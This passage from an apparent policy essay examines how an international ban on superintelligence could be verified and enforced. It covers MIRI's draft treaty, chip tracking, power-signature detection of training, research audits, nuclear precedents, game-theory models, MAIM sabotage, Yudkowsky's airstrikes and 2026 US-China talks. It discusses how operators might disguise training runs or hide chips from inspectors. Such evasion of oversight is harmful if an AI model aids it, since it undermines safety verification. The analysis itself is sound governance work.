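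Under the MIRI draft, monitors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and sale to installation in a declared data center. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, since somebody might repair it. The United States and China could also cap yearly production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

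China has its own emerging chip industry, so monitors in Taiwan would not see all chip production. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it admits international inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Finding the chips already in use

Scher and colleagues would track existing chips as well as new ones, even though new chips will soon far outnumber them, because they think the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, whatever their share of the total. Their draft would require every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to find these groups and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, which it would update every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips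 and go on using them remotely, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would generally have to move to larger sites.

Sales records are the obvious place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and the remainder to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Many of those probably belong to ordinary firms that have had no reason to publish their purchases. But if 1% of those million chips were in one undeclared building and were as fast as H100s, they could reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations in little more than a day.

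Inspectors can find the largest sites using satellite images and electricity records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at about 500 worldwide. Inspectors could visit all of those. A site with 10,000 H100s uses roughly 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which is visible in satellite images. One researcher's program for detecting data centers in such images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate of the smallest visible site rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

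| H100-equivalents in one cluster | MIRI target for monitoring it | Most useful methods for foreign inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, sales records |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, sales records |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | Day 100 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

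Outsiders can reliably detect only clusters of about 10,000 chips or more, roughly 600 times the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft. Below that size, inspectors would depend mostly on paperwork and informants. Scher and colleagues admit that the limit would be hard to enforce. Their treaty text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 chips. A cluster near the top of that range could finish a forbidden training run in about four months. However, most AI chips are in a small number of large facilities, so the first ten days of the timetable would cover most of the world's computing power.

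### Inspections on suspicion

If a whistleblower reported an undeclared data center in China, the MIRI draft would let the United States request a challenge inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. Each country would also have a say in who inspected it, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

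The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled this article, deals with the problem better. A challenge inspection under that treaty goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, though no country has ever requested one.

The MIRI draft partly makes up for the veto by having the United States and China each run its own intelligence effort. A refusal would also look like an admission of guilt. That might be enough for a large site, where satellite photographs would support the accusation, but it would be less convincing for a small one, where the only evidence might be one engineer's word.

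### Smuggled chips and location checks

Sales records also miss illegally resold chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. The first range is so wide that it mainly shows nobody has a good count. The chips are probably scattered among many companies, which makes them less useful for one enormous training run but harder to find.

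US export controls restrict where sellers may send advanced chips, but they don't require the chips to transmit their location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some means of location verification within six months of the bill becoming law. Sellers would also have to tell the Commerce Department about chips found in the wrong place. A server at a known location can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server.

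In December 2025 Nvidia said it was building optional software to help data center operators track their chips. An owner who wanted to hide chips could decline to install it, and Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips would hold up against a determined government. The bill is about exports, so it would help the United States notice a chip that had gone from Malaysia to China but would not help a Chinese inspector count the chips in Virginia.

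### Telling training from ordinary use

The MIRI draft would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors couldn't conclude that a busy data center was training a new one. But training and ordinary use leave different traces. In training, thousands of chips work on the same batch of data and then pause together, about once a second, to exchange results, whereas customers' requests arrive at random and finish at different times. Training also needs far more traffic between chips, so inspectors could require connections that are fast enough for running a model but too slow for training one.

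The once-a-second rhythm affects a building's electricity use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data center with a power meter that its operator could not control. With two readings a second for five minutes, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Disguised runs often escaped detection over five minutes, but over a full day the researchers still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they tested.

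A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for continuous use. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a compliant data center would set off the alarm about three times a day, and 500 such centers would set it off more than 1,400 times. The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so 500 centers would produce about one false alarm every two days. These results come only from simulations, and Kimpson and colleagues note that other equipment with a regular cycle could also trigger the alarm.

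In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of it running 17 language models and 25 other programs. From these they could tell training, ordinary use and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models they had left out when building their classifier. The most recognizable sign of training was the short step in which the chip updates the model's weights. An inspector would own the sensor, and so would not have to rely on the chip's own readings, which pass through software that the operator controls. But the inspector would need physical access to the chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp have not yet tested other types of chip.

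An older idea is to make developers prove what they trained. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the weights they were training. Developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it to see whether they got the same result. Inspectors could check only a sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of a company's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The same sample would almost certainly miss a run on ten chips out of a million, so this method also works best for large violations.

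*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training among the tools that do not exist "at governance grade". The MIRI draft would therefore rely at first on human inspectors, who would have continuous access to declared sites and tamper-proof cameras to help them keep watch. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site, who could examine the code and data but not take copies away. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

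| Readiness | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Usable now | Sales records, satellite images, on-site inspectors, cameras, interviews, whistleblower programs, intelligence work |
| Prototype or simulation | Power sensor on one chip, power meter for a whole site, software that spots data centers in satellite images |
| Proposal | Chips that securely log their own work, devices that check traffic between chips, proof of training, remote shutdown |

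Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring features on chips would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be available within months. They think engineers could then add the features to existing chips in a year or two, if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

Inspectors can rely on imperfect methods if they use several that work independently. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence work. They conclude that governments could eventually be confident in such a system, but that operators could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

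Baker and colleagues' conclusion applies to the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, enough to reach the threshold for the pause in Sanders and Casar's American bill. So the conclusion is more reassuring about the bill's threshold than about MIRI's lower one.

The cost of inspecting data centers is uncertain. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, spends roughly €150 million a year on checking that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A data center inspectorate might need many more people per site. Even at ten times the IAEA's figure, a year of inspections would cost much less than building one of the largest data centers.

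### Checking research

Research is harder to check than chips, which are physical objects. A better training method may leave nothing to find except some code, a few notes and what people remember. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on such work, from code reviews to sting operations. Scher cites his colleague Peter Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The 16-chip rule would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

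Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed, and place auditors in organizations whose permitted work was close to the restricted kind. Permanent auditors are not a new idea, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But auditing AI research would be harder than inspecting physical equipment, because the auditor would have to judge whether an idea would advance AI too far.

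Whistleblowers may matter more than auditors, particularly in secret projects. The draft would cancel any contract that forbade them to speak, protect them from retaliation, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher points to an American program that gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The interviews are less well designed to draw out such information, because a researcher's home government might supervise them to prevent misconduct, and a researcher who knew about a secret government project would be unlikely to mention it in front of an official.

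Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for every large run on monitored chips. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret group would eventually want more computing power than it could hide. If inspectors found a training method that nobody had published, they would have good evidence of forbidden research. These reviews would not catch a group that had its own large secret data center.

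Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it may not hold once AI systems can do most of the research. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model but very few people, so there would be hardly anyone to interview or to inform on it.

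### Uranium and chips

Nuclear inspection is the usual model for checking compliance with an AI ban. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In an AI version, chips would take the place of enriched uranium, and inspectors can count both. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. For example, the equivalent of a nuclear plant's itemized list of its material would be a data center's list of its hardware. She rated the feasibility of this as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists. A public database of news, patents and shipping records could start much sooner, because it needs nobody's permission.

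AI chips are harder to inspect than uranium. Uranium for most power plants contains up to about 5% of the isotope that bombs need, while weapons material contains about 90%, so an inspector who measures a sample learns a good deal about its purpose. An H100 chip is the same whether a company uses it to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, sometimes years later, and chips leave no similar trace.

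AI inspectors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA aims to discover within about a month if enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb has gone missing. Ten thousand H100s could complete a forbidden training run in 28 hours, after which the owner could copy the model to other computers. Seizing the chips would not remove the copies. An AI inspectorate would have to notice a violation while it was happening, or make sure that nobody outside its control had enough chips.

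The most useful precedent is probably the IAEA's failure in Iraq. Until the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq was running a secret weapons program elsewhere. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger inspection agreement, which allows visits to look for undeclared material. An exact inventory of declared chips could be just as misleading if a country had other chips it hadn't declared.

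### Privacy and power

Monitoring researchers' employment, reading their code and interviewing them about their ideas would be a serious intrusion, and a government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks of his own proposals. Real inspectors would face the question Asimov raised with Byerley's X-ray, whether a person who refuses a search is defending his privacy or hiding something.

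Baker and colleagues would limit the checks to large-scale computing, use technology that confirms compliance without revealing a company's models or data, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, similarly wants each side to be able to show that it is complying without revealing its most important secrets. Much of the technology needed for this has still only been proposed. As a simpler safeguard, ControlAI's British draft would let officials use the information they collect from compute providers only to enforce the Act.

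Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their system but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They point out that governments already carry out extensive surveillance and restrict nuclear research. Their answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but much weaker for someone who doesn't, because that person would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent an uncertain danger.

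The draft also concentrates power in the United States and China. The inspectorate would have to pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered, so a French company's records would go to Washington and Beijing. Once chips had remote shutdown features, the two governments could jointly switch off chips in other countries if they couldn't verify compliance. Military and intelligence data centers could receive lighter inspections with less access for foreigners. Neither country would be likely to sign without that concession, but a government would have the best chance of hiding a forbidden project at those sites.

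## Bringing other countries in and keeping them in

An inspection agency that reports to the US and Chinese governments is useless until both want one. Each would give up a technology it expects to be valuable and rely on a rival to do the same.

### Stop or continue

Suppose two states, A and B, are both close to superintelligence, and each can either stop or continue. A state scores 4 if it continues while the other stops, 3 if both stop, 1 if both continue, and 0 if it stops while the other continues. The table gives A's scores, and B's mirror them. In the two right-hand columns, both states believe that a superintelligence has a 25% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it, and extinction scores −10.

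| A's choice | No risk, B stops | No risk, B continues | 25% risk, B stops | 25% risk, B continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2.5 |
| Continue | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.75 |

Without the risk, A does better by continuing whether B stops (4 rather than 3) or continues (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and score 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

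When the risk is counted, A should stop if B stops and continue if B continues. Both stopping and both racing are then stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do. With these scores, the change comes once the risk passes about 7%. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is above that threshold, but President Trump evidently puts the risk below it. According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, he told Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, in September 2026 that the idea of an AI takeover was a "hoax".

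A government that wants a ban also has to convince its rival that the risk is high. If A puts the risk at 25% and B puts it at 2%, B will continue because its expected payoff is higher (3.72 versus 3), and A, knowing this, will continue too.

It also helps if each state can detect cheating by the other. Suppose both have agreed to stop, neither fears extinction, and A considers a secret project. If B notices in time, it resumes its own work and both score 1. A then gains by cheating only if B would notice less than a third of the time. When both believe in the 25% risk, A doesn't gain by cheating even if B never notices, and inspectors mainly reassure each side that the other has stopped.

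I made up these scores, and the result is most sensitive to the prize for winning. If the prize rises from 4 to 20, for a state that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, the risk has to pass 57% before stopping becomes the best reply to a rival that stops. Inspectors would have to catch cheats about 90% of the time.

More information doesn't always help, either. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between AI teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, extra teams and extra hostility made a disaster more likely. Knowing more about the other teams' progress also raised the risk, because a team that sees a close race takes more chances. The modeled teams couldn't agree to stop, so the result is an argument against unlimited transparency rather than against treaty inspections.

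Most fictional bans avoid the problem of persuading other countries because one authority already governs everyone the ban needs to cover. Nobody in *Dune* has to persuade a rival empire to accept the commandment against thinking machines, and the Mercatoria in *The Algebraist* issues its law and sends ships to enforce it. The main exception is McAulty's novel, in which the country with the ban loses much of its territory. *Dune* does have one rule for armed rivals, the Great Convention on nuclear weapons, which rests on the threat of retaliation.

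### A coalition led by two rivals

Scher and colleagues build their draft treaty around the United States and China, the two countries that could make it fail. These countries would be the first members of the Executive Council, which would set policy, approve the budget and appoint a Director-General to run the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. The Council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council's members would also pay for it.

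Other countries could join the coalition without getting a seat on the Council, which could invite some of them to its debates. This gives them little say, and Scher and colleagues expect that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and others with large armies or economies, would join only if it suited them. Scher and colleagues leave the list of seats to negotiation. India has refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968 because it considers the treaty's division of states into nuclear and non-nuclear discriminatory, and several countries could raise the same objection to a treaty run by two governments.

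In return, members would get security and supervised access to AI. Only they could own or run AI chips or chip factories in quantities that might matter for superintelligence. Non-members would face export controls on both. These controls would be a fairly strong incentive to join, because so few companies make the chips and the machines used to produce them. They would have less effect on chips already in a country that refused to join, and they would weaken as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a project needs.

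Every member would promise to assist, "or not impede", reasonable measures to stop superintelligence in countries outside the treaty. China would therefore have to stand aside if the United States put pressure on a Chinese ally, and vice versa. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires much less. It forbids the nuclear powers from helping others get the bomb but doesn't commit them to tolerate anyone's efforts to stop its spread.

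The coalition would begin with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions against a country that broke the rules. In the table's terms, sanctions that took 3 points from a caught cheater would lower the detection rate needed from a third to a sixth. If sanctions failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Scher and colleagues are vague about what this includes, but they note that countries have intervened before to stop violations of nonproliferation agreements. Their draft provides a process for settling disputes first. It also presumes that any unauthorized training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent before acting.

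These measures work much better on a small or medium-sized country than on China or the United States, neither of which would vote for sanctions on itself. If one of them caught the other running a large secret project, it could leave the treaty and resume its own work, or attack the project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a suspected secret project against the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

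### Getting there in stages

No government is ready to sign any of this, so in Appendix C Scher and colleagues propose that countries start with transparency and confidence-building measures, which require little of them, and take more substantial steps as political will grows, until the full agreement is in place. Separate treaties would probably cover different parts. Nuclear arms control also developed in stages. Governments agreed on the IAEA's statute in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. In 1991, after nine years of on-and-off negotiation, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which cut their arsenals.

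An early step might be a promise to report serious AI accidents. Counting chips would forbid nothing, but it would be harder to accept because it reveals a good deal about a country's industry. Countries would give up the most under a cap on training. This order would let each side see the other keep small promises before relying on it for a large one, which is what two states in the right half of the table need.

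Building up to a treaty in stages is more plausible than suddenly agreeing a sweeping one, but the people who think a treaty is most needed also think there is the least time for stages. Thirty-five years passed between the IAEA's statute and START. Scher and colleagues warn that superintelligence could arrive soon, and that with each year of delay more chips spread and secret facilities become more likely. A government could also take the easy steps, get credit for them and go no further.

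### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, offers a way to manage without a ban. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that no major power would let a rival win lasting dominance through AI, and that any major power could wreck a rival's project that seemed about to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction."

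Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a state that starts by spying on its rival's AI projects. If one began to look like a bid for dominance, the state could covertly spoil the training, then launch cyberattacks on the data center's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the site. They think states could already do much of this. To keep the conflict from escalating, they want governments to make clear in advance what they would attack and in what order, and to build large data centers away from cities. They also propose keeping chips and dangerous models from terrorists. They have little faith in a moratorium, because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and they think a treaty nobody can verify would have no force.

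MAIM is attractive because it doesn't require countries to trust each other or sign a treaty. A government that ignored every treaty would still have reason to fear sabotage.

Critics, including analysts at RAND, a research organization that works for the US military, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an obvious attack, but under MAIM it has to attack first, based on intelligence about software in another country. It's also unclear what would trigger an attack. If AI systems are doing the research, a project could go from ordinary to decisive within months, with few signs visible to satellites. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, because the owner can keep copies of the weights at other sites.

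Supporters can reply that the threat only has to be likely enough to work that racing to build superintelligence would be too risky. That's fair, but a government that doubts the threat may be tempted to test it. A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its data centers or put them underground, which would make other countries more suspicious. The greatest danger is that one nuclear power mistakes another's routine training run for an attempt at superintelligence and bombs the other country.

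MAIM and the MIRI draft treaty overlap, because if either of the two leading powers cheated on the treaty, the other would have little to fall back on except sabotage or a renewed race. But the treaty would give both sides inspectors and an agreed limit on operations, so a government would know much better whether the other had broken the rule before doing anything drastic.

### Yudkowsky's air strikes

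Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, the March 2023 TIME article in which he explained why he hadn't signed the pause letter. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap training compute, and lower the cap over time. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted the nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

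Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, which he denied. He meant that governments should use conventional weapons to enforce a treaty, even against a nuclear-armed country. States do enforce some rules by force, so the idea is less unusual than it sounds. But he had written openly about military force, which most supporters of a ban leave out, and opponents have quoted him ever since.

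His conclusion depends on his estimate of the danger. Someone who believes that a data center is 95% likely to kill everyone could rationally accept a strike with a 5% risk of nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. For someone who puts the danger at 1%, the same strike would risk a catastrophe to prevent a less likely one. Governments would have to agree on the estimate in advance, but they disagree about it.

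Past attacks on nuclear programs have had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting far more people and money into a secret program. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which reporters have traced to the United States and Israel, broke about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and set Iran back perhaps a year. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, which made it harder for the attackers to see what was left.

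None of these countries had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and Soviet officials hinted at doing so in 1969, but neither country attacked. The record therefore gives more support for threatening force against a weak state than against China or the United States, where most frontier AI is.

### What two weapons treaties support

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped draft the treaty but was secretly expanding a weapons program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least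 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

This is good evidence that a ban without inspections won't hold back a determined great power. It also supports the MIRI draft's reliance on whistleblowers, since a defector revealed what satellites had not. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other has hidden chips. In 2001 the United States rejected the inspection system that negotiators had finally drafted for the convention, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and military secrets. AI companies could make almost the same complaint.

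The Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors and 191 parties. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Israel probably also had a bomb when the treaty took effect in 1970, which would make six nuclear-armed countries. There are now nine, including India, Pakistan and North Korea. North Korea joined the treaty, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

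Only three more countries have acquired nuclear weapons in more than half a century, which is a good result, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't deserve all the credit. American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and American pressure stopped programs in South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them. This record fits the argument that two superpowers acting together could bring most other countries along.

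Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence built outside an AI treaty as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has already failed several times. Its record supports the weaker claim that inspections, benefits and pressure can slow the spread of a technology and limit the number of countries that need watching. Even that could be useful for AI, because it could give researchers more years to work.

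The closest model for the MIRI draft's membership rules is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rather than either weapons treaty. The protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and barred members from trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out. From 1990, a fund also paid poorer countries to comply. These measures made joining the better choice for a government, whatever it thought about ozone. Manufacturers already had substitutes for many of the chemicals, but nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that offers the same rewards.

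### The House of Lords debate

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer working with ControlAI, asked the British government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that speakers widely agreed about the danger but agreed very little on what to do about it.

Hunt cited the nuclear agreements that rivals reached in the 1980s, in a worse political climate. Hunt also cited Mary Warnock's committee, which recommended a 14-day limit on research with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited the Montreal Protocol and said incorrectly that every country signed it within two years. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, and membership became universal only in 2009.

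Lord Markham, a Conservative, replied that if North Korea could get nuclear weapons, which need huge and visible plants, it could more easily build a superintelligence in secret. He feared that whoever built one first would take everything. He's probably wrong about the present, because frontier training still needs data centers that satellites can find, and al-Qaeda, his other example, has none. He may become right if algorithms keep improving. He mainly objected to a one-sided moratorium, which wasn't what Hunt had asked about.

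Two independent peers also had doubts. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought that nobody could enforce a moratorium and supported a commission on the ethics of superintelligence instead. He also asked for a consultation on regulating AGI, including the pros and cons of making companies open their models to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. Lord Patel, who shared the worry about machines escaping control, said that moratoriums will not work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, would have liked one but saw no chance of it while Trump was president. Supporters emphasized a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that he would back a pause if every other company and country joined, which is the situation on the right-hand side of the table.

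Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, did not address the moratorium. She described the testing of more than 30 models, £15 million for research on keeping AI under control, and regulation of AI where people use it. She argued that Britain's safety depends on being competitive in AI.

Des Browne, a former defence secretary, made the case against that view later in the year in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI. He proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a machine that nobody can control. The argument holds if superintelligence cannot be controlled, but governments disagree about whether it can.

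### The appeals at the United Nations

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched an appeal for control of frontier AI models. The same day, the UN's new scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", as quoted by Aguirre. He counts 22 countries behind the appeal, but the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission.

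They ask companies to test AI systems before release and give independent evaluators access, and they ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest request is for UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems cross certain thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

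The leaders didn't ask for a ban or a pause. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and names no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. The signatories do include the Netherlands, the home of ASML, so they have more leverage than their own AI industries would suggest. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objected that a world treaty would take years while the companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he would rather governments used existing European law and hacking laws now, with prison sentences for executives.

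Two days later Sam Altman, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio spoke to the Security Council. Bengio described a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Amodei asked for an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons, common tests, and international reporting of accidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control are "not a reason to pause" development or to set up a new global structure. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. This goes well beyond what Lloyd offered in January, but it would still regulate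 AI rather than ban it.

### China's position and the talks with Washington

China says publicly that people must stay in control of AI and that nobody should use this as a reason to hold China back. When Amodei called for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). At the Security Council, China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and emergency response but warned against blocs that force countries to take sides. He also urged countries to promote open-source models. This would be a problem under a ban, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

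Chinese officials don't dismiss the risk. Mint's report on the spokesman also mentions an updated framework in which China's internet regulator tells developers to watch for AI that advances beyond people's ability to control it. Beijing had some reason to distrust this proposal. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes that Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on chip exports. An offer to slow down together while one side stays ahead scores well below 3 for the side behind. It's hard to tell from China's reply to Amodei how it would answer an offer of equal limits, because no American government has made one.

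The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

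Trump made the limits of this clear when he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his claim to be ahead by at least a year, which is more than independent estimates suggest. Because he believes that he is winning comfortably and that the danger is a hoax, he sees no reason to stop.

On 10 November or shortly before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China AI dialogue had begun. He expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself, according to The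 Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese version is less specific. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi tells Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the Shenzhen agreement widens an earlier promise. Neither government has announced a way to check compliance with the new agreement, and an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved one. The agreement wouldn't restrict the training of any AI model. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

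## How a ban would end and what waiting would cost

A government that agrees to stop building advanced AI will want to know when it may start again, and so will its rivals. Some proposed bans would end after a fixed period or when a new regulator decides. Others would last until scientists solve a hard problem, and some would be permanent.

| Ban or pause | Ends when | Who decides | Evidence | Achievable during the ban? |
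| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 letter | At least six months pass | The calendar, unless governments step in | None | Yes |
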